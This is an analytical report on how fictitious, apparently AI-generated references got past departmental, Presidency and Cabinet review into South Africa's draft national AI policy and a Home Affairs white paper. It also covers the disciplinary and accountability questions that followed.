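The coverage of the hearing names no reviewers. In its April statement, the ANC Parliamentary Caucus referred to "multiple layers of departmental review" but did not say what they were. The MK Party listed who normally handles such a policy but offered no evidence that each of them had read this one.

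In April Malatsi promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance, so he evidently believed that somebody in the department had the job of checking the document. At the hearing, ITWeb reported, he mentioned "various interventions that the ministry had with the policy document". The ministry here means the minister's office and advisers, as distinct from the department under its director-general. At least two groups, then, should have read the draft after the drafters finished it.

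It is less clear whether the department's top management read the draft before it went to Cabinet. Omega Shelembe, the acting director-general, signed the foreword on 9 April, but this was eight days after Cabinet's second discussion, so his signature does not show that he had read the draft by then. The department was therefore still completing the document the day before publication, when it could presumably have removed a bad reference.

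No one has explained what the department's reviewers were looking for. "Quality assurance" can mean anything from proofreading to testing the evidence behind each proposal.

### The minister's account in May and September

Malatsi told MPs in May that nothing had raised a red flag and that his office had not verified each reference. He also made a garbled remark about how his office read drafts. He seems to have meant that drafts sometimes carry a disclaimer about unverified references and that this one did not. If so, his office took the missing disclaimer as a sign that the drafters had checked the references.

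He went further at GovTech 2026 in September. Schutters reported that he insisted his side's feedback on the policy had been robust from the first draft. Whitehead's headline, "We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography", gives the failure he admitted. This suggests that his office checked none of the references, whereas his words in May could have meant that it checked only some.

The two accounts are otherwise consistent if Malatsi's office read the proposals closely but ignored the reference list. This is plausible, since ministers and their advisers care mainly about what a policy would do, but nobody has published the feedback. If it was as robust as he says, the ANC group was wrong to imply in April that his office lacked diligence altogether. But he also gave up a possible excuse, because his office had a chance to look at the references each time it commented on a draft.

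The number of chances the ministry had to catch the false entries depends on when they were added. If they were in the first draft, the ministry missed them in every review. If they were added just before the draft went to Cabinet, the ministry may have reviewed only versions without them, then skimmed the last one for changes to the content. Even then, comparing the final draft with the previous one would have shown all seven as new.

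### Disclosure and verification

According to Moonstone, Malatsi suggested that the failure to disclose the use of AI, rather than the use itself, had turned a drafting mistake into a credibility problem. The reasoning is that reviewers have limited time and spend it where they expect problems. They would have expected problems if a note had said that the drafters used ChatGPT. Nobody wrote one, so they treated the draft like any other and concentrated on its content. Malatsi accepted that the department also needed its own checks, but said that without them it was "not able to pick up on these fictitious references".

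The claim that reviewers were "not able" to detect the false references is wrong, because a reader can find out that a reference is false without knowing how it arose. Neither McCrindle nor News24's reporters had a disclosure to go on, and McCrindle found six suspect entries with only a tip about one journal. The missing disclosure explains why nobody alerted the reviewers, but not why they didn't check the references.

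Disclosing the use of AI might not have led reviewers to check the references. If the two suspended officials had disclosed only the use they later admitted, editing with ChatGPT, a careful reviewer would have had reason to reread the prose, but not necessarily to look up journal articles. If the references came from the translated Chilean document, an honest statement about the department's own use of AI might not have covered them. Only in Malatsi's version, in which the drafters used AI for the references themselves, would disclosure have directed reviewers to the reference list.

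Malatsi said the department lacked "AI authentication and verification systems", a phrase that combines tools for detecting machine-written text with tools for checking references. Detection software relies mostly on style, and an entry in a reference list has hardly any. Even a perfect detector would reveal only where the entry came from. People can invent references and language models can produce correct ones, so somebody still has to check that the cited work exists. Malatsi presented verification as a safeguard for when disclosure fails, but the references would have needed checking even if the drafters had disclosed everything.

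A fairer defence of the department is that reviewers normally rely on drafters' good faith. Senior officials cannot redo all their subordinates' work, and even academic journal referees rarely look up every work an author cites. Before language models, a drafter who cited an invented article had usually made it up or copied it from someone who had, and reviewers could reasonably assume that a colleague had done neither.

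But a drafter acting in good faith can still trust ChatGPT and pass on an article it invented. This risk was well known by early 2026, and the department had less excuse than most for overlooking it, because its own draft called for human oversight of generative AI. When Malatsi withdrew the draft, he said that the lapse "proves why vigilant human oversight over the use of artificial intelligence is critical" (Daily Maverick, *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy after hallucination revelations*, 2026).

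Relying on good faith also becomes riskier as the number of reviewers grows. If quality assurance staff trust the drafters, managers trust the quality assurance staff and the ministry trusts the department, a document can go through three reviews without anyone checking a single reference. The Citizen's *AI policy collapse forces reset Malatsi calls expert panel* quotes Malatsi as blaming "the overlap in oversight", which would fit this situation, but "overlap" is probably a mishearing of "lapse", since Mzekandaba's report of the same remarks mentions only "the oversight".

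Malatsi conceded a lack of expertise at the hearing, but that explains even less. The department's AI policy lead had told Daily Maverick in 2025 that developing the policy was "an act of acknowledging that we don't know enough". Not knowing enough might excuse poor judgement about how to regulate AI, but looking up a journal article requires no knowledge of AI.

### What a spot check would have found

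A reviewer did not have to check all 67 references to discover that something was wrong. Suppose that six were false, the number Malatsi gave MPs, and that a reviewer picked *n* entries at random and looked them up. There are C(67, *n*) ways to choose *n* entries from 67, and C(61, *n*) of them include only genuine ones. The chance of finding at least one false reference is therefore:

1 − C(61, *n*) / C(67, *n*)

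A check of five entries has a 38 per cent chance of finding a false one, since the chance that all five are genuine is 61/67 × 60/66 × 59/65 × 58/64 × 57/63, or about 0.62. The table gives the chances for larger samples and for two other assumptions.

| Entries checked | 6 false out of 67 | 7 false out of 67 | 7 false out of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 43% | 65% |
| 10 | 64% | 70% | 90% |
| 20 | 89% | 93% | Over 99% |

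The first column of percentages gives minimums, because News24 reported "at least six" false references. The second is based on the seven false references in News24's and Article One's combined lists. The third leaves out the 28 submissions on the 2024 framework, which the department had received itself and had little reason to look up. A reviewer who checked ten of the remaining 39 references would very probably have found a false one.

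One would have been enough, because anyone who finds an invented article in a government policy has an obvious reason to check the rest.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer picks entries at random and recognises a false reference on looking it up. Real reviewers might do worse if they chose laws and standards they already knew, or failed to find an article and assumed it was behind a paywall. They might also do better, because the false entries looked different from most of the list. All seven are among the eleven entries with titles in quotation marks. A random check of two of those eleven would have had an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry, although the significance of the quotation marks is easier to see in hindsight.

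A check of five entries would more likely than not have missed the problem, so a department that had made one could reasonably have called itself unlucky. Two people each checking five independently chosen entries would have had a 62 per cent chance of finding the problem, and four people would have had an 86 per cent chance. Several layers of review can help in this way, but only if the reviewers at each layer check entries themselves.

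### How long a full check would have taken

A reviewer can check that an article exists by searching for its title in a search engine or Google Scholar. A genuine article usually appears at once, with a link to the publisher. If it doesn't, the reviewer can look up the contents of the cited issue on the journal's website. For entry 9, the reviewer would look up what the *South African Journal of Philosophy* printed on the cited pages. If the article is not there, the reviewer can search for the authors and, as a last resort, write to the editor.

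The first step takes a minute or two. All of them together might take a quarter of an hour, not counting the wait for an editor's reply. A rough estimate for the whole list follows from this:

| Type of entry | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions, checked against the department's own files | 28 | 1 | 28 |
| Other genuine works | 32 | 3 | 96 |
| Fictitious works | 7 | 15 | 105 |
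| All entries | 67 | | 229 |

By the figures in the table, the job takes just under four hours. Doubling every figure would still make it only one working day, and about twenty months passed between the framework and the draft. Nobody would expect a minister to do it personally, but a junior official who had not worked on the draft could have.

### Real works that do not support the claim

These four hours would cover only the first half of verification, checking that each work exists. Checking that the work supports the claim that cites it takes longer, because the reviewer has to obtain the work, find the relevant passage and compare it with the policy. Twenty or thirty minutes per reference would be quick, and a long report cited without a page number could take much longer.

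Some errors fall between the two kinds. Entry 30 confuses two international standards that both exist, so a reviewer who searched for either the number or the title would have found a real document and stopped checking. Linardon and colleagues found that such errors are common when a language model supplies the references.

The draft's text does not connect most of the works in its reference list to any claim, so nobody could have checked whether those works supported the policy. A reviewer could have read the source in each of the 24 footnotes and compared it with the claim, perhaps ten hours' work, without coming across any of the seven fictitious entries. This lends some support to Malatsi's statement that the substance of the draft had raised no red flags. A close reading of the proposals would not have led his advisers to the false references. They would have had to go through the list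 itself or ask the drafters for copies of the articles on it.

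## The route to Cabinet, and a second policy with fictitious references

Readers outside the department and Malatsi's office could also have caught the fictitious references. Before Cabinet could approve the draft for publication, officials had to submit it to the Presidency (the department that supports the president) and then to several committees of directors-general and ministers. Nobody is on record as questioning a reference at any of these stages.

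### What the rules require

Two official documents describe the route to Cabinet. The Presidency's *Socio-Economic Impact Assessment System (SEIAS) Application Manual* (2020) describes how departments assess the likely effects of a policy before Cabinet considers it. Cabinet approved SEIAS in 2015 to replace an earlier scheme that focused on costs and benefits to business. The Presidency's *National Policy Development Framework 2020* (2020), which Cabinet approved in December 2020, covers how departments should write a policy and who has to approve it.

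Officials carry out the first SEIAS assessment while they are still comparing ways to deal with a problem. The second is more detailed and covers the option they have chosen. They have to work out who would benefit, who would bear the costs, what could go wrong and how they would handle disputes, and report whom they have consulted. They send the assessment and the draft policy to a unit in the Presidency called Policy and Research Services. The unit passes the assessment to experts across government, collects their comments and returns them to the department. This takes 7 to 14 days on average, or 30 for a complex proposal.

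The unit then issues a sign-off form for each step. A cluster form, valid for two months, lets the department present the draft to the government's clusters, which are groups of departments with related work. A preliminary form, valid for six months, lets it ask Cabinet for permission to publish the draft for comment. After the comment period, the department needs a final form before Cabinet can approve the policy. The Cabinet Office, also in the Presidency, must check that a SEIAS form accompanies the draft, but it can do this without opening the draft.

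Each cluster has a committee of directors-general and another of ministers. A Cabinet committee, a smaller group of ministers responsible for one area of policy, considers the draft before the full Cabinet does. The clusters exist mainly to coordinate departments, so an official from another department would naturally look for conflicts with that department's work. Under the Presidency's framework, Cabinet should also receive a memorandum, briefing notes and the SEIAS report. A minister could follow the discussion from these papers without reading the reference list at the end of the 86-page draft.

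Departments do use this route. Slides on an integrated planning policy (Parliamentary Monitoring Group, 2023) record one SEIAS certificate for the clusters and another for Cabinet. The planning officials then took the policy to a cluster of directors-general and a Cabinet committee, and Cabinet approved it in September 2022.

Neither the manual nor the framework requires anyone to check references at any stage. The closest thing to such a rule is advice in an appendix to the framework, which encourages drafters to appraise each piece of evidence for its trustworthiness. A drafter who followed this advice would have had to look for the seven articles, and would have discovered that they did not exist. The same appendix directs readers to an "Appendix 6" for appraisal tools, but the framework has only five appendices, lettered A to E.

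The framework also has a template for policy documents, in which "References" is the last heading before the annexures. The template has no instructions on what belongs under that heading or whether the text must cite the works listed there. The framework makes the officials who develop a policy responsible for ensuring that credible evidence informs it. In effect, the drafters are responsible for checking their own references, and a later check would be needed to catch their mistakes.

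In the framework, the Presidency took on a broader duty to "quality assure the design quality of public policies", but it did not define "design quality". The phrase more naturally refers to whether a policy is well constructed than to whether its sources exist, although a critic could argue that a policy with invented evidence is badly designed. Both documents predate ChatGPT by two years.

### What happened to this draft

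The law firm Michalsons dates the draft's SEIAS certification to early February 2026. By 24 February, according to another law firm, Baker McKenzie (2026), the department had told MPs that the draft had cleared SEIAS and that the directors-general in every cluster had agreed to it. Nova News reported that the directors-general of the cluster that deals with governance and state capacity had approved sending the policy to Cabinet.

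Neither firm says which sign-off form the Presidency issued in February. If it was the cluster form, all five clusters must have considered the draft within about three weeks, which would have left little time for close reading. If it was the preliminary form, the Presidency had probably issued a cluster form earlier, and so had at least two chances to look at the draft.

If someone added the false references after early February, the SEIAS reviewers in the Presidency approved a version without them and could not have caught them. The SEIAS file should contain the draft the department submitted, so the Presidency could probably check whether the references were already there.

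Acts Online's *Draft National Policy on Artificial Intelligence Progresses to Economic Cluster* (2026) lists the economic cluster committee, a Cabinet committee and Cabinet itself as the steps remaining after the certification. The officials hoped to complete all three in March, and Cabinet approved the draft that month.

| Stage | What it is mainly for | What is known about the draft |
|---|---|---|
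| SEIAS review in the Presidency | Costs, benefits, risks and consultation | Certified in early February; type of form unclear |
| Clusters of directors-general | Coordination between departments | All five had agreed by 24 February |
| Ministers' cluster and Cabinet committee | Coordination and political agreement | Planned for March |
| Cabinet | Deciding whether to publish for comment | Approved on 25 March |
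| Government Gazette | Publication | 10 April, a day after the signing of the foreword |

The draft did not move unusually fast overall. The Presidency's framework gives 12 to 21 months as the minimum for developing an evidence-based policy and getting it approved, and about 19 months passed between the department's 2024 framework and Cabinet's decision. The adoption stage, from the clusters to Cabinet, may have been quicker than normal. The guideline for it is three months, and the AI policy took about seven weeks if that stage began with the certification in early February.

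### The briefing to MPs on 24 February

The department briefed the committee while the draft was between the directors-general and the ministers. The two main press reports disagree about who gave the presentation. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Timeline for SA's national AI policy revealed*, names Mlindi Mashologu, the deputy director-general for digital society and economy. TechCentral names Alfred Mmoto, the deputy director-general for policy development and strategy. Both may have spoken, or one reporter may have confused them.

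MPs heard that the government would publish the draft in March for 60 days of comment, finalise the policy in the 2026/27 financial year and have regulations and guidelines in place by 2027/28. TechCentral reported that Mmoto stressed human oversight and told MPs that government could not use AI "as just a black box" when someone applied for a public service. He also warned about misinformation and deepfakes.

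Most of the questions Mzekandaba reports were about the policy's consequences. MPs asked about jobs, skills, where data would be stored, discrimination and how the public would hear about the consultation. Some wanted the department to finish sooner than 2027/28. Jordan-Dyani agreed that it should review the time frames, and said that "a lot of work has already been done". Nobody seems to have asked what evidence the policy rested on, or who had checked it. It would be unfair to blame the MPs much for this, because they had no particular reason to expect invented articles, and the department was there to explain a policy it had not yet published.

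Shaik Imraan Subrathie, who questioned Malatsi about the use of AI three months later, chaired the meeting in Diko's place. Jordan-Dyani attended as director-general, which suggests that Omega Shelembe was only standing in for her when he signed the foreword in April. If so, she was already running the department while the draft was on its way to Cabinet, so the process she explained in May took place partly under her management.

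A remark from February makes part of her later explanation about Chile more believable. Mashologu told MPs that the department's 2024 framework had benchmarked strategies from the Netherlands, Chile, Thailand, Norway and Rwanda, so the department had an ordinary reason to have a Chilean document. The remark does little to show that the fictitious references came from Chile, since none of them appears in the 2024 framework.

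Neither press report mentions whether MPs had the text of the draft. Descriptions of the policy from the meeting suggest that people who followed it were relying on the presentation. TechCentral reported 14 pillars and Baker McKenzie described five, but the draft published in April has six. The law firm also thought the most significant news from the briefing was a decision to leave regulation to existing authorities rather than a single AI regulator, but the April draft proposed a new AI Regulatory Authority.

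The officials may have summarised the draft loosely, or their listeners may have misunderstood them. The draft may also have changed between February and April. In that case, the directors-general had agreed to a version that differed from the published one in more than its references, and their agreement is even weaker evidence that anyone outside the department had seen the final reference list.

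### What Cabinet approved

*Draft AI policy approved for publication for public comment* (SAnews, 2026) shows that Cabinet had approved the draft only for publication and had not adopted it as policy.

Cabinet has some defence, because ministers expected to see the policy again after the public had commented, with a new SEIAS form, and could reasonably have left the details until then. This defence is stronger for the proposals than for the references, because people commenting needed to be able to look up the sources.

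The date of the approval is slightly uncertain. SAnews gives it as 25 March, "combined with" a special Cabinet sitting on 1 April. Ministers may have discussed the draft at both meetings, or the government may have issued one statement covering both meetings even though only the first dealt with the AI policy.

The version they received matters more. If officials could add a foreword after Cabinet's approval, they could also have added or replaced a reference list, and neither SEIAS nor Cabinet approval would have covered it. No official has publicly said whether the list Cabinet received was the one in the Gazette.

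### The Home Affairs white paper

On 30 April, four days after Malatsi withdrew the draft AI policy, the Department of Home Affairs, under its minister, Leon Schreiber, announced that it had found apparent AI hallucinations in its Revised White Paper on Citizenship, Immigration and Refugee Protection. Cabinet had already approved the policy. In South Africa, a white paper is a comprehensive statement of the government's final position on a subject.

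The second policy's subject was more immediately contentious than AI. Moyo (2026), in *Home Affairs officials suspended over AI 'hallucinations'*, summarises the main changes. South Africa would limit asylum claims from people who had passed through, or found protection in, another safe country. Applicants for citizenship would face a points system and fixed application windows. The policy would also introduce new visas for remote and skilled workers and a digital population register using biometric data.

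News24's reporters also could not verify large parts of the reference list, according to Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026). Some academic titles were fictitious, and reports supposedly from international institutions had links to pages that did not exist. Several entries combined two sources, neither of which the reporters could trace. Others gave a real title with the wrong authors and date.

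These faults are more varied than those in the AI policy, where the seven known fictitious entries are all journal articles and most of the other references appear to be genuine. The white paper's list looks more like one that a language model produced in full. Not every faulty entry is necessarily invented, since a wrong author or date could also be ordinary carelessness. The dead links especially suggest that the review was poor, because a reader could have found them by clicking, without searching for a journal or writing to an editor.

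The Department of Home Affairs announced in *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use* that it had placed a chief director on precautionary suspension that afternoon and would suspend a director the following Monday. It described the director as involved in the drafting and the chief director only as belonging to the relevant unit. The more senior official may therefore have been suspended for managing the work rather than doing it. The DCDT suspended two officials on the same day.

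Home Affairs also hired two law firms, one to manage the disciplinary process and the other to review every policy document the department had produced since 30 November 2022. TechCentral noted that this was the release date of ChatGPT. The department described it as the release of the first large language model to the general public, but the public could already use earlier models. The date is still a sensible starting point, since few officials are likely to have written documents with a language model before then.

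The department promised to design "AI checks and declarations" for its internal approval process. It did not say what the checks would involve, or whether anyone would look up the references.

Schreiber's department withdrew the reference list and kept the white paper. The department argued that the hallucinations did not affect the reforms, because the body of the paper did not cite the references and the reforms had come from consultation across government and with the public. This is plausible up to a point, since governments often decide on immigration policy for reasons that have little to do with academic articles, and removing an uncited list changes none of the proposals.

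The department's conclusion is less reassuring about how it wrote the rest of the policy. The conclusion came from an initial internal review, and the department qualified it with the words "it seems". If an official used a language model to produce the references, someone may also have used one for parts of the text. The department did not say whether it had checked for this before declaring that the body still accurately reflected the government's position.

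Malatsi could have made the same argument, because the text of the AI policy does not cite its seven fictitious articles either, but he withdrew the whole document. One reason he and Schreiber acted differently may be that Malatsi's policy was still a draft, open for comment, which the department expected to revise anyway, while Schreiber's was settled policy. Hallucinated references were also especially embarrassing in a policy on AI, whether or not the text cited them.

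The results of the two law firms' work are harder to trace than their appointment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1548* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harm involving AI, still listed only three reports in late November, all about the suspensions. The catalogue depends partly on submissions, so this is weak evidence about whether the firms have finished or what they found.

### Whether Cabinet saw the white paper's references

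Home Affairs said that someone had apparently generated the references and attached them "after the fact". This most naturally means after officials had finished writing the text, but it leaves open whether Cabinet had already approved the paper. The department called the references an appendix to a "recently Cabinet-approved" paper, which would be true in either case.

TechCentral assumed that the reference list was in the copy that went to ministers. It wrote that two Cabinet-approved documents had cleared internal scrutiny "with manufactured references attached", but it offered no evidence about that copy. It also dated Cabinet's approval of the white paper to 3 April, but that was Good Friday, a public holiday, so it was more likely the date of an announcement. Cabinet may have approved the paper at its meeting on 25 March or 1 April, which would mean that it dealt with both documents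 within about a week.

What went wrong depends on when the reference list was added. If it was in the papers Cabinet received, the Presidency, the clusters and the ministers all had a chance to notice the dead links and untraceable reports, and none of them did. If an official added it later, they couldn't have noticed, but someone in the department could attach new material to an approved policy and publish it under Cabinet's authority without sending it back. That is embarrassing for a reference list, but it would be much more serious if an official could change a proposal in the same way.

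Comparing the annexure to the Cabinet memorandum with the published white paper would answer the question. The disciplinary investigation would need to do this anyway to establish when the list appeared and who had the document at the time.

### Do the two cases show a gap in Cabinet's process?

Under the rules, a department can meet every written requirement on the route to Cabinet without anyone outside it looking up a single source. The two cases are useful mainly as evidence of whether this gap matters in practice, though that evidence has some weaknesses.

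Nobody has established which version of either reference list Cabinet received, so officials may have added both lists after approval, though this is rather unlikely. The two policies that News24 reported also don't show how common fictitious references are, because a news outlet has little reason to report on a policy whose references are all genuine. Two failures among a hundred policies would suggest that most drafters cite properly, and would be far less alarming than two among three. The Home Affairs review could provide part of the missing total, at least for one department, if the law firm also counts the documents without problems.

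The white paper strengthens the case in one respect, because it had already been through public consultation, whereas Cabinet had approved the AI policy only for comment. Defenders of the AI policy can therefore say that a further round of review would have caught its fictitious references. Under the Presidency's manual, a policy that has been through consultation needs an updated impact assessment and a final sign-off form. If the white paper's reference list was attached by then, this second round of review failed as well.

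Both documents also listed references that their text did not use. The Presidency's template may have encouraged this, since it has a heading for references but does not require departments to use them in the text. An official who had finished writing a policy could easily ask ChatGPT to fill the empty section. There is no direct evidence that this happened in either department, but it would explain why the false references were at the back of both documents and why nobody reading the proposals came across them.

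Ministers need to be able to rely on the documents they receive, so somebody should check the references before Cabinet meets. The SEIAS review would be a good stage for this, because the Presidency already receives the draft then and withholds its form until the department has dealt with its comments. Checking a list as long as the AI policy's would take about half a working day, which would fit easily into a review of one or two weeks.

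A check at that stage would still miss anything officials added later, as they may have done in both cases. The department would have to repeat the check on the final text, or confirm before publication that the reference list had not changed. Confirming that would take minutes, since ordinary office software can compare two versions of a document.

### Rules for the whole government

The measures Home Affairs announced apply only to its own internal approvals. Neither Schreiber nor Malatsi could impose a reference check on other departments. A rule for all departments would most naturally come from the Presidency, which wrote the manual and the framework, or from Cabinet. When Cabinet approved the withdrawal of the AI policy in June, its decision covered only that policy.

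According to the German government's development agency (GIZ, 2026), the Presidency was already leading a suitable German-funded programme, which runs from October 2025 to September 2028. It aims to strengthen SEIAS with new methods, introduce quality standards for the evidence departments use to make policy, and train policy advisers. The programme began six months before either scandal, but its quality standards would be an obvious place to require that cited sources exist. The 2020 framework was also due for review in its fifth year, around 2025.

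The AI policy itself will have to go through the process again. Reuters reported that at the May hearing the department expected to take a revised version to Cabinet by November 2026. A preliminary form issued in early February would have expired in early August, and a cluster form in April, so under the existing rules the department needs a new sign-off from the Presidency. The Presidency's reviewers will this time have a strong reason to check the reference list.

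## The suspended officials and the question of who answers

On 30 April, Director-General Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani suspended two officials with immediate effect. She said "the irresponsible use of AI tools" had compromised the draft policy (Moyo, 2026, *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy*). She called the suspensions an "initial step" and promised to communicate the outcome.

By the time she spoke to MPs on 26 May, Moonstone reported, the department had appointed an investigating officer and chairpersons for the disciplinary hearings. She expected the hearings to begin within weeks and intended to conclude the process within 60 days. The department could point to no other consequence management so far, although The Citizen reported that officials called such measures non-negotiable if the public was to trust the department again.

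Under public service rules, only the chair of a disciplinary hearing can extend a suspension beyond 60 days, so the department had a practical reason to appoint chairs before the investigation ended.

### What the 60 days measure

The rules for suspending an official depend on rank, which the department has not disclosed for either person. The main disciplinary code for public servants is Resolution 1 of 2003, an agreement between the government and trade unions. Senior managers come under a separate handbook, whose clause on suspension appears in the Labour Court of South Africa's *Dlamini and Others v Independent Police Investigative Directorate and Another* (2016). A department may suspend a senior manager who allegedly committed a serious offence if it believes that the manager's presence might jeopardise the investigation, or endanger people or state property. The suspension is on full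 pay, and the department must hold a disciplinary hearing within 60 days. The chair of the hearing decides on any further postponement. Resolution 1 is almost the same, but its deadline is "a month or 60 days", depending on the complexity of the case and the length of the investigation.

The 60 days therefore run from the suspension to the disciplinary hearing, and the clause sets no deadline for a verdict. Jordan-Dyani's target was more ambitious, since she aimed to conclude the whole process in 60 days. It was also ambiguous, because the period could end on 29 June, counting from the suspensions, or on 25 July, counting from her appearance before MPs. Under the rules, only the June date matters.

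The leading case on missed deadlines involved Johannesburg's state attorney, whom the justice department had suspended in March 2008. The attorney argued that after 60 days the department had lost the right to continue the suspension or hold a disciplinary hearing. Molahlehi (2009), in *Lekabe v Minister Department of Justice and Constitutional Development*, accepted only the first point. The judge ordered the department to let the attorney return to work within five days, but allowed the disciplinary case to continue. The judge thought the clause was meant to stop employers from using long suspensions to sideline people who had fallen out of favour. An earlier court had barred disciplinary action against two employees after a 368-day suspension, but Molahlehi considered that decision wrong.

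The Labour Court followed Molahlehi in *Dlamini*, and added that if nobody has appointed a chair by the deadline, the employee must return to work. An arbitrator at the ELRC, the education bargaining council, has read the clause in Resolution 1 more narrowly, as a deadline for the hearing and not a limit on the length of the suspension. But in *Minister of Labour v General Public Service Sectoral Bargaining Council*, which concerned the same resolution, the Labour Court upheld a finding that a suspension of more than 60 days was an unfair labour practice.

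If the DCDT missed the June deadline, it probably did not lose its case against the two officials. They could at most have demanded to return to work, and only if no chair had extended the suspension.

### Whether the officials broke a rule

The department objected to undisclosed AI use and unverified sources, and did not treat AI use itself as misconduct. This objection is more precise than "irresponsible use", but it raises the question of whether any rule required the officials to disclose AI use or verify sources when they were working on the draft.

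Under South African labour law, an employer who wants to dismiss someone for misconduct must generally show that the employee broke a rule or standard they knew or should have known about. The employer must also have applied the rule consistently.

The department's case on disclosure looks weak. Malatsi had cited no guideline in force at the time, and the department promised to formalise its expectations in future. Leon Schreiber, the home affairs minister and coordinator of the DA's ministers, announced on 30 April that all DA ministers would from then on require "AI verification" when approving policies. His statement, which appears in BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy* (2026), suggests that they had no common requirement before. The DCDT could still have had an older instruction that covered ChatGPT, or a manager could have asked the officials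 directly whether they had used it.

Malatsi seemed to think that the officials had broken an unwritten rule. EWN's *Malatsi says there’ll be consequences for those responsible* quotes him as saying "there's a feeling of being misled", and reports that he suggested the department had relied on its contributors' professional integrity. But officials who edit a document with common software, when nobody has told them to report it, have not obviously misled anyone.

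A charge of failing to verify the references would be stronger, because it does not depend on a rule about AI. Anyone who lists an article as a reference implies that it exists, and the Presidency's 2020 framework already made drafters responsible for ensuring that their evidence was credible. The department would still need more than an official's admission to editing the document with ChatGPT. It would have to show that the official had added the false references or had the job of checking them.

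The requirement of consistency could also make the disciplinary case harder. Malatsi's own side had not verified each reference either, so an official could reasonably ask why the same omission was misconduct in one case and an oversight in the other. The department would have a good answer if it could prove that the official had added the references. The dated drafts therefore matter for the disciplinary case as well as for explaining where the references came from.

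The most serious charge would be knowingly citing works that did not exist. Nobody has publicly alleged this, and an official who honestly trusted ChatGPT or the Chilean document would not be guilty of it.

### Why only two people

MPs feared scapegoating because the draft had passed through many levels of review, yet only two people are known to have faced consequences.

Jordan-Dyani said the process was not meant to be punitive, which is hard to take literally because a disciplinary hearing can end in dismissal. She probably meant that the department was not looking for someone to punish.

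She could have given a better answer by citing the rules. A precautionary suspension protects an investigation, so the number of people suspended is a poor guide to the number at fault. Joburg ETC quotes her as telling MPs that the department had to be able to investigate without the officials' involvement. A manager who had only failed to check the reference list might deserve a warning, which the department could issue without suspending anyone.

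The need to protect the investigation does not explain why the department would suspend only junior staff, if it did, because senior reviewers can usually influence an investigation more easily. No one has announced charges against a reviewer who was not suspended.

It can still be fair to treat the person who introduced a false reference more severely than a colleague who trusted it. The objection is most persuasive if someone was specifically responsible for quality assurance and was not investigated, since Malatsi's promise of consequences also covered quality assurance.

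Malatsi largely conceded the wider point when he blamed the department's systems as well as its people. Disciplining two officials does not change those systems. The officials could have checked their references, but they were hardly in a position to decide how the whole department reviewed its policies.

### Misconduct, management and political responsibility

Much of the argument about who should answer runs together three kinds of responsibility, which depend on different evidence and lead to different consequences.

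| Responsibility | What it depends on | Who judges it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official's misconduct | Whether the official broke a known rule or standard | The chair of a disciplinary hearing | Anything from a warning to dismissal |
| The director-general's management | Whether the department had adequate checks and somebody responsible for them | The minister and the president | New procedures, a poor performance assessment or, if there was misconduct, discipline |
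| The minister's political responsibility | Whether he explained the failure and put it right, as well as any fault of his own | Parliament, the president and voters | Criticism, resignation or dismissal |

Section 16B of Acts Online's *Public Service Act, 1994* (1994) requires the director-general to carry out the sanction that the chair of a disciplinary hearing pronounces in a misconduct case. She does not decide whether the official is guilty. If the official exercises a right to an internal appeal, the director-general must wait for the result.

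Judging Jordan-Dyani's management would require different evidence, such as who had the duty to check references, what instructions they had, and whether she knew that nobody was checking them. A director-general can run a poor system without committing misconduct, and the coverage contains no allegation that she did. But when Malatsi told MPs that the department had no adequate verification system, he was describing a management failure, whether or not he meant to criticise her.

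Directors-general can be disciplined. When one faces a hearing, section 16B makes the minister responsible for carrying out any sanction. In *Department of Public Works v Vukela and Others*, a letter suspending the head of the public works department set the same 60-day deadline for a hearing. The Presidency (2020) announced that President Cyril Ramaphosa had suspended another director-general after delegating the power to investigate to the minister of public service and administration. That case therefore did not depend on an investigation by subordinates.

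The division of work between ministers and directors-general is also changing. The Government Gazette's *Public Service Amendment Act, 2025* (2026) appeared nine days before the draft AI policy, and one of its stated purposes is to move administrative powers from ministers to heads of department. As a director-general gains control over how a department works, it becomes more reasonable to ask her to answer for its internal checks.

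That would not relieve Malatsi of political responsibility, which does not require personal fault. He answers to Parliament for his department even if his officials misled him. He met part of that responsibility by apologising and appearing before MPs, and he was still in office in September, when Schutters reported on his plans for the new draft.

The ANC study group's charge that his office lacked diligence is different because it is a claim of fault, which requires evidence of what his advisers read and what they told the department.

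### An investigation by the head of the department

Malatsi told Jordan-Dyani to investigate the department she runs. This was the normal procedure for the disciplinary part. According to the Department of Public Service and Administration's *Public Service and Administration clarifies reported suspension costs*, heads of department are responsible for managing discipline. The Public Service Commission, an independent body that monitors the public service, could not have taken over that part. A parliamentary reply published by the People's Assembly describes discipline as a management function in which the commission has no mandate to interfere.

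But Malatsi had asked for more than a disciplinary case. In his letter to Diko, according to Mzekandaba, he described a full investigation into the circumstances. Such an investigation would have to examine whether the department's management, which included Jordan-Dyani, had arranged for anyone to check references. She had also suspended the two officials and described some of the evidence to MPs, and she would have to carry out any sanction. MPs therefore had little besides her own assurance that the investigation would extend as far up the department as the evidence justified, though this does not show that she acted unfairly.

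Other departments, including Home Affairs, have brought in outsiders. The Department of Health's *Health announces disciplinary hearing outcomes* describes a case over a communications contract that was investigated by an outside audit firm and the state's Special Investigating Unit. An independent senior lawyer chaired the hearing. In 2020 the Department of Public Service and Administration's *Public Service and Administration on discipline management* mentioned a pool of retired judges willing to chair high-profile cases. The DCDT does not appear to have disclosed whether its investigating officer or chairpersons came from outside.

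An independent chair would protect the two officials against an unfair verdict but do less about scapegoating. The chair can rule only on the charges the department brings, and cannot add a reviewer whom the department chose to leave out. To answer the MPs' objection, someone independent would have had to decide whose conduct to examine. Malatsi could have commissioned an outside review of how the draft was approved and still left the two disciplinary cases to Jordan-Dyani.

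### No published outcome

By early December 2026, news reports, written parliamentary replies and committee records did not appear to give any outcome for the suspended officials. It was also unclear whether their hearings had taken place.

Long delays are common in such cases. The Department of Public Service and Administration counted 674 officials on precautionary suspension or transfer at the end of December 2025, 516 of them for more than 90 days. Departments blamed postponements, appeals, complicated cases, a lack of capacity, and a shortage of people to present cases and chair hearings. The figures overstate how long a typical case takes, because cases that finish quickly drop out of the count. The DCDT had already appointed its chairpersons in May, so a shortage of people to chair hearings was less of an excuse for it than for most departments.

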